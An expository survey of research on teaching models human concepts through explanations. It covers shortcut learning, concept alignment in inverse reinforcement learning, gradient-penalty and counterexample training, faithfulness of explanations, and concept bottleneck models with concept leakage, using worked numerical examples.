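# Teaching Models Human Concepts Through Human Explanations, and Testing Whether They Learned Them

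## Shared concepts and the ways a human explanation enters training

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples paired with correct answers, such as photographs with labels. The people who supply the answers usually know why they are correct, and researchers have long looked for ways to teach the model those reasons too. A person can mark the pixels that matter, label intermediate features, write a sentence justifying the answer, or explain the purpose behind a rule. The aim is a model that judges cases by the concepts people use, so that people can predict how it will handle unlabelled cases. But a model can learn to produce explanations that resemble human ones while deciding on other grounds, and much of the research concerns how to tell whether this has happened.

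### Right answers on the wrong grounds

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches, and the other was a deep neural network. Both scored very well on categories such as "horse". The team then computed heatmaps, which divide a model's output score among the pixels. On a horse photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which held a source tag, text crediting the picture's origin. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried these previously unnoticed tags.

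To check the heatmaps, the team edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector model's "horse" score but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". The neural network, though, recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that made their pictures square. Features like the tag and the padding are shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but are not what the label means.

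Here, a concept is a way of grouping situations that a person or a model uses to make judgments. The Fisher vector model grouped tagged Ferraris with horses, whereas the human group contains only horses. The two groupings mostly agree on the test photographs, so the test score could not distinguish them.

Ordinary training has no term that favours human concepts. It reduces the mismatch between output and label, so a mane and a source tag are equally useful if they predict the label equally well. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, lists this among the basic obstacles to explaining neural networks, which it describes as "in no way constrained to use human-like concepts".

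Language models also pick up shortcuts. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, report that a model can answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", apparently because the nonsense has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?". They trained versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, on facts from Wikipedia, using a separate sentence pattern for each kind of fact. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts in their usual pattern but only 40% when the same facts were written in another kind's pattern. Accuracy in the usual pattern was still 93% when key words were swapped for their opposites, which should have changed the answers. With random words it fell to 13%, so the Paris question is an extreme case. The antonym result is more worrying because those sentences still read normally.

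This matters most in new situations, where two groupings that agreed on the training data can differ. Someone who assumes that the model's "horse" is the human "horse" will wrongly predict the model's answer for the Ferrari. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reject the view that this problem will fade because larger models trained on more data converge on human concepts. They argue that machines that outperform people will tend to widen the gap. Chess offers some support. Researchers extracted concepts absent from human games from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters understood the concepts but had trouble where they clashed with accepted ideas of good play. Scale may well remove crude shortcuts like the source tag, but the concepts that replace them won't necessarily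 be familiar to people.

A shared vocabulary is weak evidence of shared concepts. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) give the example of a classifier that had learned the label "wolf" to mean the snow behind the wolves. They also borrow W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The pointing is consistent with the word meaning the rabbit, a stage in its life or an undetached part of it. They use "concept alignment" to mean the degree to which a model's concept covers the same cases, and plays the same part in decisions, as the human concept of that name.

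### Why values depend on concepts

An earlier paper from the same group makes a formal case that this comes before any attempt to give machines human values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, work in inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers a person's goals from their actions. The observer sees a path ζ, a list of positions and moves, and asks which reward function R (how much each outcome is worth to the person) would make that path likely:

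P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

To compute P(ζ | R), the observer has to assume something about how the person believes the world works. The standard assumption is that the person plans with the true dynamics T, the rule for where each move leads. Rane and colleagues drop it. People plan with a construal T̃, a simplified version of the task built from the concepts they are using at the time, and the observer should infer both unknowns together:

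P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Their example is Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food place, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can enter only through a building, and she does not know the building is unlocked. So she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked wrongly concludes that she likes fast food better.

The grid shows buildings as blue blocks, unlocked passages as light-blue "notches", and the two shops as a pink goal and a yellow goal. To illustrate the error, suppose a walker crosses three grids. In the first, both goals are reachable without notches. In the other two, the walker can reach pink only through a notch. The walker goes to pink in the first grid and to yellow in the other two. Assume that a walker who sees both goals as reachable picks the preferred one 90% of the time, and that a walker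 who sees only one as reachable always goes there.

| Hypothesis about the walker | Grid 1: pink | Grid 2: yellow | Grid 3: yellow | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, knows about notches | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Prefers yellow, knows about notches | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Prefers pink, does not know | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Prefers yellow, does not know | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

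An observer who assumes the walker understands the notches considers only the top two rows, and gives "prefers pink" a probability of 0.009 / 0.090, or 10%. An observer who starts with all four rows equally likely gives it 0.909 / 1.090, about 83%, so the two draw opposite conclusions about the walker's values from the same path. In simulations by Rane and colleagues, the standard method likewise confidently chose yellow for a walker who preferred pink, while the joint method chose pink. The two methods performed about equally when the walker understood notches.

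They also state that an observer can lose at most γ · Rmax / (1 − γ)² · D by ignoring construals. Here γ is the discount on later rewards, Rmax is the largest single reward, and D is the greatest disagreement between T and T̃ about any one move, which runs from 0 to 2. With γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and a notch that the walker takes for a wall, D is 2 and the bound is 180, although no policy could collect more than 10 in total. The bound allows a large loss but doesn't show that one occurs, so the evidence for a real loss has to come from the simulations.

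In the human experiment, 100 people watched the same four sets of paths and judged whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal the walker preferred. Between 98% and 99% judged the preference correctly in three of the scenarios, and 70% did in the hard one, where the walker preferred pink and did not know about notches. People's judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's, but each correlation rests on only four scenarios. The instructions also told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, so the result shows that people can use this information when someone points it out, but not that they look for it unprompted. The researchers wrote the joint method's two possible construals by hand, and they acknowledge that real settings have countless more.

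*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) goes further, criticizing reward functions for recording that a person values an outcome but not why. If Alice values the bakery only for its pastry, a robot that has learned only that the bakery has high reward will still walk there when the pastry has sold out. Alice could easily state her reason in a sentence, but a path on a grid gives little information about it.

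### Three routes into training

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, sorted existing methods by the role an explanation plays in the mathematics of learning. It can be a prior (a restriction on which models count as good), a target the model must predict, or an input the model reads. Using explanations as inputs is awkward for teaching because someone has to write one for every new case, and free-form explanations tend to give the answer away. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) found that game-playing agents trained to predict explanations did worse when they also received them as input, presumably because they could copy them to the output without learning the task. Explanations used only during training avoid these problems, and they enter by three main routes.

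A constraint limits what the model may use. A person marks the corner of the photograph as irrelevant, and training then minimises

label error + λ · (measured reliance on the marked region)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The reward goes to low measured reliance. Of the three routes, this is the only one whose signal refers to how the model reaches its answer, and its weak point is the measurement. The 2024 research agenda warns that a method for inspecting a model may stop being valid once training optimises against it. The reliance can then persist after the measurement has ceased to show it.

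An extra output makes the model predict the explanation alongside the answer:

label error + λ · (difference between the model's explanation and the person's)

This method rewards the model for writing explanations that resemble the human ones. The hope is that it also affects the model's answers, because the same network produces both. To output "bone spur present", the network has to compute something that tracks bone spurs, and its answer may come to use that, although nothing in the formula requires it to. Hase and Bansal found that earlier studies with written explanations as targets had reported no gain in task accuracy, and called it "surprising and possibly concerning" that models could learn to write coherent explanations with no visible effect on the task. But accuracy can miss such an effect, since the two horse classifiers both scored well for quite different reasons.

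The third route is training text. A language model learns by predicting the next word of documents, so people can write their reasons into documents and train the model on them. Each word is a target when the model predicts it and an input when the model predicts the word after it. A written reason can apply to cases that no dataset lists, but training rewards the model only for predicting what a person who gives such reasons would write next. Researchers have to test the model's behaviour to find out whether it also acts on those reasons in new situations.

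### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated. A faithful explanation describes what determined the model's output, while a plausible one convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Their example of the danger is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend. They argue that human ratings cannot establish faithfulness, because a person who could see that an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

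An explanation can also help users without accurately describing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, catch more errors and do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresented the model's reasoning.

Training a component on human-written explanations does not guarantee that the new explanations it produces will be faithful. This is the central worry about teaching through explanations. A signal that compares a model's explanations with human ones gives the same score to a model that has learned the concept and reports it as to a model that has learned what such explanations look like. The second case is style imitation, in which text or maps resemble human explanations without tracking the model's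 own computation. A thought experiment about a guarded vault presents an extreme version, in which an imitator and an honest reporter score alike. A similar problem, called concept leakage, occurs in classifiers built on named concepts when the score for a concept also carries information about the answer that the human concept does not contain.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) produced a very pure case of style imitation. They trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written reasoning was in some cases indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Since the model never received an X-ray, nothing it wrote about how one looked could have been a report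 of what it based its answers on.

Models that receive images can also answer many questions correctly without them. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on medical image questions. Average accuracy was 62.63% with all inputs and 53.96% with the text alone. They caution that this does not mean the models never use images.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured faithfulness by activation patching, which overwrites a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes at a given layer) to see what changes. Models with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones. The paper stresses that its sample was small, and larger models generally did better. A correlation across models is also weak evidence of what happens when training directly optimizes for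 plausibility.

To tell imitation from a real report, we need a test that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues this about a tool that turns activations into sentences. According to the paper, a sentence explains something only if it yields predictions about what the model would do if the described state were changed, and someone must then check those predictions by intervening. Removing the source tag was a test of this kind.

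Even a model that doesn't imitate anyone can give an unfaithful account in words. The 2024 agenda calls this problem concept mismatch. Where a model's concept has no human counterpart, its written reasoning may approximate that concept with the nearest human one, which can make the reasoning unfaithful. If the Fisher vector model could write, the nearest word for its category would be "horse". Readers would accept the word, but it would mislead them about how the model classifies the Ferrari. The agenda suggests conversation as one possible remedy, since a person can question a language model and may gradually learn an unfamiliar concept from its replies. It leaves open whether directly supervising a model's written reasoning makes that reasoning more or less faithful.

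## Image classifiers told which pixels to ignore

Someone who notices the source tag in the horse photographs can mark it, and training can then discourage the model from using the marked pixels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced a training method based on this idea and tested it on an altered copy of MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each altered image had a 4 × 4 grey square in a random corner. In the training images the square's brightness was 255 − 25y for digit y, so it revealed the digit, but in the test images the brightness was random. A small network that scored 96% on the ordinary test digits scored 99.6% on the altered training images and 55% on the altered test images.

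The ISIC collection of skin-lesion photographs, which researchers use to train skin-cancer classifiers, contains a similar shortcut that nobody added on purpose. Some photographs of benign lesions show a coloured plaster beside the lesion, and a model can learn to treat the plaster as a sign that the lesion is harmless. Both shortcuts are easy to mark because a person can outline them without including any of the digit or the lesion.

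### The gradient penalty

To penalise reliance on a pixel, training needs a number for it. Ross and colleagues used the input gradient, the rate at which the model's output f changes as the pixel's value changes. If someone changes pixel i by a small amount δ, the output moves by about δ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, so a gradient of zero means that small changes to the pixel make almost no difference. Their loss, the quantity that training minimises, is

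L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here n runs over images, k over classes, i over pixels and j over the network's weights θ. The first term is the label error, where yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives class k for image n. The second term is the gradient penalty. Aₙᵢ is 1 if a person has marked pixel i of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the term penalises only gradients inside the marked region and is zero for an unmarked image. The last term is weight decay, which discourages large weights and so favours smoother functions. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the gradient penalty and the weight decay.

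Suppose an image has four pixels. Pixel 1 is part of the digit's stroke, bright in a "1" and dark in a "0". Pixel 4 is the corner patch, which follows the same pattern in training. The other two are always dark. The training "1" is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and the person marks pixel 4. The model turns a score s into the probability of a "1" by p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If s′ is the slope of the score with respect to pixel 4, then log p has slope (1 − p)s′ and log(1 − p) has slope −ps′. The bracket in the penalty is their sum, (1 − 2p)s′.

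A model that uses only the patch might have s = 4x₄ − 2. For the training "1" this gives s = 2, p = 0.88 and a label error of 0.127. The bracket is −0.76 × 4 = −3.05, and its square, 9.28, times λ₁ = 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.093. A model that uses only the stroke, with s = 4x₁ − 2, has the same label error and no penalty. The table adds two more models and uses the λ₂ of Ross and colleagues, 0.0001. Its last column gives each model's probability of "1" for a test "1" with a dark patch.

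| What the score depends on | Label error | Penalty | Weight decay | Total | Test "1" with a dark patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.127 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.129 | 0.88 |
| Stroke and patch equally | 0.127 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.151 | 0.50 |
| Patch, in a straight line | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.002 | 0.222 | 0.12 |
| Patch, through a switch | 0.127 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.130 | 0.12 |

In the first three rows, the penalty works as intended, and the model that uses the stroke has the lowest total. The fourth model is a small network whose score stays at −2 until the patch's brightness passes 0.1, rises to 2 at 0.9, and stays there. In the training images, the patch's brightness is always exactly 0 or 1, where the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero even though the model depends entirely on the patch. Its total is almost the same as the correct model's.

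Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, object to the original penalty because, in a strongly curved function, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. They instead penalise the largest gradient within a set distance of each training image, changing only the marked pixels. In the example, a search that takes the patch's brightness below 0.9 finds a slope of 5, so the penalty applies again. Computing the true maximum is intractable for a real network, so they approximate it by random sampling, by a stepwise search or by calculating an upper bound. On decoy digits, accuracy for the group of images on which each model does worst was 22.4% with no penalty, 85.4% with the original penalty and 94.7% with the upper bound.

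The usual way to choose λ₁, keeping the value that does best on held-out data, is unreliable here because held-out data normally contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues advise raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the label error. With that setting, their network's accuracy on the decoy test digits returned to the level it had reached on ordinary digits.

### Correcting a model in a loop

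All this requires someone to already know about the shortcut. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed a procedure for finding it, called explanatory interactive learning. The program selects an example, usually one for which the model's prediction is uncertain. The model predicts a label, and an attribution method scores how much each part of the input contributed. They used LIME, which randomly changes parts of the input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. A person then checks the label and the highlighted parts, correcting the label if it is wrong and marking the highlighted parts if the label is right but they are irrelevant. The program makes copies of the example, called counterexamples, that keep the label but have random values in the marked parts, and the model is retrained with them.

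They tested the counterexamples on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with decoy squares added. An uncorrected network scored 48% on the test images. One counterexample per training image raised accuracy to 82%. The gradient penalty reached 85%, and more counterexamples did better still.

They also ran a small study on trust, in which 17 students watched a system learn to classify tiny black-and-white images. The predictions were the same in every session. Without explanations, 35% believed the system had learned the correct rule. With explanations, 65% believed it when the highlighted pixels settled on the right places, and 12% when they did not. People evidently treat such maps as evidence of what a model has learned, which is reasonable only if training has not changed the map without changing what the model relies on.

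### Six methods on the same images

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop as four steps (select, explain, obtain feedback, revise) and compares six ways of revising. Four penalise attribution on the marked region, each using a different attribution method. One uses Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. The fifth, HINT, rewards Grad-CAM attribution on the right region, and the sixth adds counterexamples.

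They also devised a wrong-region score, the share of pixels in the marked region whose attribution is above a threshold, such as the average over the test maps. The table gives their results for decoy digits. The same network scores 98.8% when trained and tested without decoys. In the last column, the masks covered an arbitrary patch of background that contained neither digit nor decoy.

| Method | Test accuracy | Wrong region lit: gradient | Wrong region lit: Grad-CAM | Wrong region lit: LIME | Accuracy change with arbitrary masks |
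|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% | – |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% | +3.3 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% | −4.2 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% | −22.1 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty | 97.1% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% | +17.8 |
| HINT (reward) | 96.6% | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% | +4.1 |
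| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% | +0.3 |

All six methods recovered most of the lost accuracy. The gradient penalty reduced the gradient score to zero, and the Grad-CAM penalty nearly did the same for the Grad-CAM score, but LIME still highlighted about a third of the patch in both cases. Much of that is probably error in LIME, which also highlighted 36.9% of the patch for the network trained on counterexamples. The counterexample method never optimises an attribution map, and its network scored 98.9% on images with random patch shades, so it can hardly have been relying on them. The gradient penalty's 0.0% makes it look better than it is, because an equally accurate network that had not trained against the gradient score got 7.3%.

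The same check isn't possible for the skin photographs, because nobody has a copy of the data without the shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues instead tested on photographs with no plasters, where the uncorrected network scored 88.4%. The Grad-CAM penalty cut the Grad-CAM score from 35.2% to 0.9% and the LIME score from 63.6% to 34.7%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. The gradient penalty halved the gradient score, from 33.2% to 16.6%, with accuracy at 88.1%. Friedrich and colleagues count the lower scores as an improvement in the explanations.

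A second test set gives some reason to doubt that the penalties stopped the models from using the plasters. It has the same malignant photographs, but its benign photographs all show plasters. The uncorrected network scored 93.0% on it, 4.6 points more than on the set without plasters. The gap was 3.9 points after the Grad-CAM penalty and 6.1 after the gradient penalty. Friedrich and colleagues read the higher scores as a sign that the models still used the plasters to some extent. The benign photographs differ between the two sets, so some may be easier to classify, but the gap would probably still have shrunk a good deal if the models had stopped using the plasters.

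Ghitu and colleagues did find a change in behaviour on skin photographs when they looked at the group with the lowest accuracy. The gradient penalty raised accuracy in that group from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered the average across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. They measured how much the gradients could vary and concluded that the penalised network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as to the plaster. Their random-sampling version raised the lowest group's accuracy to 78.2% and the average to 87.3%.

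The skin results of Friedrich and colleagues are consistent with the 2024 research agenda's warning that a model can keep relying on a shortcut after measurements no longer detect it, as happens with the switch in the four-pixel example.

### Marking the right region instead

A person can mark relevant pixels as well as irrelevant ones, but Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients in the irrelevant region because nobody knows how large they should be in the relevant region. A confident model should often have small gradients there, since a slight change to a clear "7" leaves it a clear "7".

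Rewarding the right region also leaves the shortcut available. The second model in the four-pixel table satisfies such a reward by responding strongly to the stroke, but its output still favors neither class when the patch is dark. HINT seems to have had this problem. On the digits it recovered most of the accuracy, yet Grad-CAM highlighted more of the patch than before, 46.8% against 38.7%. On the clothing images with decoys it scored 58.2%, about the same as the uncorrected network's 58.3%, while the gradient penalty reached 89.4%.

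Penalties have the opposite weakness, since they rule out only what somebody thought to mark. On the skin photographs, maps of the network trained with the gradient penalty showed that it was using the dark corners of some pictures, a shortcut Friedrich and colleagues had not known about. HINT's maps highlighted the lesion more reliably. The researchers suggest combining the two kinds of feedback.

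### Random, wrong and missing marks

If a method works because it teaches the model the person's reason, it should stop working when the masks are arbitrary. Some methods fail this test. In the comparison of six methods, the contextual-decomposition penalty gained 17.8 points from arbitrary masks and 18.2 from correct ones, so the content of the masks hardly mattered. Friedrich and colleagues doubt the method's reliability for this reason. The gradient penalty passed, gaining 19.9 points from correct masks and 3.3 from arbitrary ones, which is within the variation between runs. It gained nearly as much, 19.6 points, from masks that covered only half of each decoy.

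The same worry had already arisen for models that answer questions about pictures. Earlier work had found that the gains from training these models on human-marked regions persisted when the marks were random. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) started from that finding and trained models to answer correctly from the relevant region alone, be uncertain without it, keep their attribution off the irrelevant parts, and match it to the human marks. On computer-generated scenes, with questions distributed differently from those in training, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random marks it was 33.3%, so the gain depended on the human marks. Most of the older methods did not beat ordinary training.

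Ying and colleagues also compared accuracy with plausibility, meaning how closely a map matched the human marks, across four million predictions. When separate tests rated the maps as faithful, predictions with more plausible maps were more often correct. Predictions with highly faithful and highly plausible maps were right about 90% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for those with faithful but implausible maps. For unfaithful maps, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy.

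*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer, a type of image model, on records of where people looked in pictures. Its control was stricter than random marks because the control model received the same records, shuffled between pictures. The first model matched human gaze better than the control on all five measures, so the advantage came from what the records showed about each picture. This is evidence that the model learned something from people, but these measures are close to what training optimised.

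The evidence conflicts on how well these methods work when only some images are marked. Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen marked images were enough for the gradient penalty to work on decoy digits. Ghitu and colleagues found that the penalty's worst-group accuracy dropped quickly as the share of marked images fell, whereas their upper-bound version held up until no marks were left. They reduced weight decay along with the number of marks, which may explain the difference, since they argue that the original penalty depends on heavy weight decay. They also report that the quality of the marks matters more than the quantity.

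### Changing the picture instead of the map

Counterexamples use a person's marks to alter the training images rather than the attribution map. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this difference matters. They pasted clothing images onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background matched to the type of clothing, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. They then measured accuracy on images where the shortcut was assigned at random.

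On average, objectives that acted on the attribution map raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points and accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies of the images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. The largest gains came where the shortcut was strong, so averages over weak and strong shortcuts understate the best results of either approach. Removing the background also worked poorly against the colour cast, which covers the clothing too.

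Dembinsky and colleagues trained against the plain gradient, which also improved the maps from related gradient methods. Maps from LIME, SHAP (which also works by altering the input) and occlusion (covering parts of the image) improved less. The researchers expected this because the plain gradient was their training signal. They explain the wider gap, between maps that looked much better and behaviour that changed little, by Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. With the corner square at 95%, combining all the objectives made the network more accurate and less dependent on the square, and made its maps much more plausible, but the maps became a worse guide to what the network responded to. In their interpretation, training had moved the maps towards the clothing further than it had moved the model.

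*Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) found a similar split in medical images. Across four networks, even a light penalty greatly increased the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and the regions annotators had marked. The classification score, which combines missed and false findings, varied by only about 0.02 to 0.04 as the penalty grew heavier.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, avoided attribution maps when they judged what their models had learned. Their training alternates between two steps. The first reduces label error as usual. The second blanks out everything except the region that justifies the label, computes the network's internal features for what remains, and adjusts one added layer so that the features of the full image resemble those of the masked image.

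The tests used new shapes but kept the same rule. One set of networks learned to tell triangles pointing up from triangles pointing down, with marks on the tip and part of the base. They were tested on pentagons, each a vertical slice from the middle of a triangle, which point the same way but lack the triangle's outer corners. After 100 training images, networks trained on labels alone scored 67.3%, those with a gradient penalty 60.5%, and those with the two-step method 85.5%. Another set learned to tell cartoon foxes with triangular heads from cats with round heads, and was then tested on bare triangles and circles. After 500 images, the scores were 76.4%, 79.5% and 89.0%, in the same order.

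Networks trained with labels alone on the same 50 fox and cat pictures agreed with one another on only 56% of test pictures, compared with 93% for the two-step method. The labels had allowed them to learn different rules. With 1,000 training pictures, only a tenth of them foxes, the two-step method had no advantage on the bare shapes, scoring 82.5% against 83.4% for labels alone. The gradient penalty did poorly, but this is little evidence of how it handles decoys, since these training pictures contained no planted shortcut for it to remove. Tao and Shokri also trained on pictures with planted shortcuts, and their method again did best on clean test images, though they acknowledge that it cannot force a model to use only the right reasons.

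## Classifiers that must reason through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models restrict what a network can use through its structure, so nobody has to mark pixels. The network first predicts a list of human-named concepts, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Early versions were less accurate than ordinary neural networks, so many researchers assumed that using human concepts reduced accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested that assumption on two tasks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

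In one task, the network grades the severity of osteoarthritis from a knee X-ray on a four-level scale. The dataset has 36,369 X-rays, with radiologists' ratings of ten concepts that doctors use for this grading, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the other task, the network identifies a bird's species from a photograph. The photographs come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 species, and the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes such as black wings.

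### Three ways to train the two halves

The first half of the network, g, predicts concepts from an image x, and the second half, f, predicts an answer from those concepts, so the full prediction is f(g(x)). The true concepts are c and the true answer is y. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, each of which sums its errors over all the training images.

| Scheme | What training minimises |
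|---|---|
| Independent | concept error(g(x), c) for g, and separately label error(f(c), y) for f |
| Sequential | concept error(g(x), c) for g, then label error(f(g(x)), y) for f with g fixed |
| Joint | label error(f(g(x)), y) + λ · concept error(g(x), c) for both halves at once |

In the independent scheme, f learns from the true concepts and receives predicted ones only when the model is in use. In the sequential scheme, f can adapt to the mistakes g tends to make. Joint training also lets the label error change g, so g can alter its concept predictions to help predict the label. The weight λ sets how strongly the training loss penalizes concept errors, which limits these changes.

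The next table gives the errors on held-out images. The X-ray figures are root-mean-square errors, and the grade runs from 0 to 3.

| Model | X-ray grade error | Wrong bird species | X-ray concept error | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | – | – |

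On X-rays, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the standard network trained on all of it. On birds, the independent and sequential models did clearly worse than the standard network, but joint training closed most of the gap.

The bottleneck also gave some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs, pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appeared on many backgrounds in training, and the background was a poor guide to it. The standard network got 62.7% of the test birds wrong. The bottleneck models got between 48.2% and 49.6% wrong, which still leaves much of the problem unsolved.

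### Correcting a concept

If a concept bottleneck model mistakes an artefact for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct the predicted value for "bone spur", and the model recomputes the grade. A standard network doesn't allow this kind of correction. Koh and colleagues simulated the corrections using stored labels, without a clinician. Replacing two predicted concepts with their true values cut the X-ray grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

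Because its f had learned from true concepts, the independent model had slightly higher error than the others with no corrections, but the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, putting in the true concepts slightly raised the error. Low concept error did not guarantee useful corrections. Replacing f with a linear layer made corrections less effective, although the models had been about as accurate before any correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

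The bird results need more caution because of how the concept labels were made. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) traces them to the original collection, in which a single annotator marked each photograph and recorded how visible each attribute was. Koh and colleagues replaced these marks with a majority vote within each species. If most crow photographs showed black wings, every crow received the label. All photographs of a species therefore share the same 112 labels, which work as a code for the species. A network can correctly predict a white belly by recognising the species, even when the belly is out of sight. Koh and colleagues corrected only concepts visible in the photograph, and still called the bird results optimistic.

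The X-ray labels vary from image to image, so they don't have this problem. Even with such labels, though, accurate concept predictions are weaker evidence that a network learned the concept than they seem. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used attribution maps and found that a network can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to it.

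### How a concept score comes to hold the answer

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) examines a very small case with two binary concepts, c₁ and c₂, where the answer is "yes" if either is present. The network's scores are soft, meaning they can take any value between 0 and 1.

When c₁ is absent and c₂ is present, the concept error pushes the score for c₁ towards 0. But the label error pushes it up, because the right answer is "yes" and f has learned that a high score for c₁ favours "yes". When both concepts are absent, the right answer is "no", and both errors push the score down. The score for c₁ therefore ends up higher in the first case than in the second, although c₁ is absent in both.

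The size of the difference depends on λ. The usual concept error for an absent concept is −log(1 − score), so raising the score from near 0 increases the weighted concept error at a rate of about λ. The label error can push the score up if it falls faster than that as the score rises. The rate needed at λ = 0.01 is a hundredth of the rate needed at λ = 1.

Suppose that the four possible inputs are equally common and that joint training has produced these scores.

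| c₁ | c₂ | Right answer | Score for c₁ | Score for c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| absent | present | yes | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| present | absent | yes | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| present | present | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, both scores identify their concepts perfectly, so a test of concept accuracy detects no problem. But the score for c₁ alone now gives the answer, since it is above 0.25 exactly when the answer is "yes". If f has learned to use it that way, someone who sees that c₁ is absent from the second input and correctly sets its score to 0 will turn a right answer into a wrong one.

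This is concept leakage. Its definition uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states it as an inequality between the predicted concept Ĉᵢ, the true concept Cᵢ and the answer Y:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

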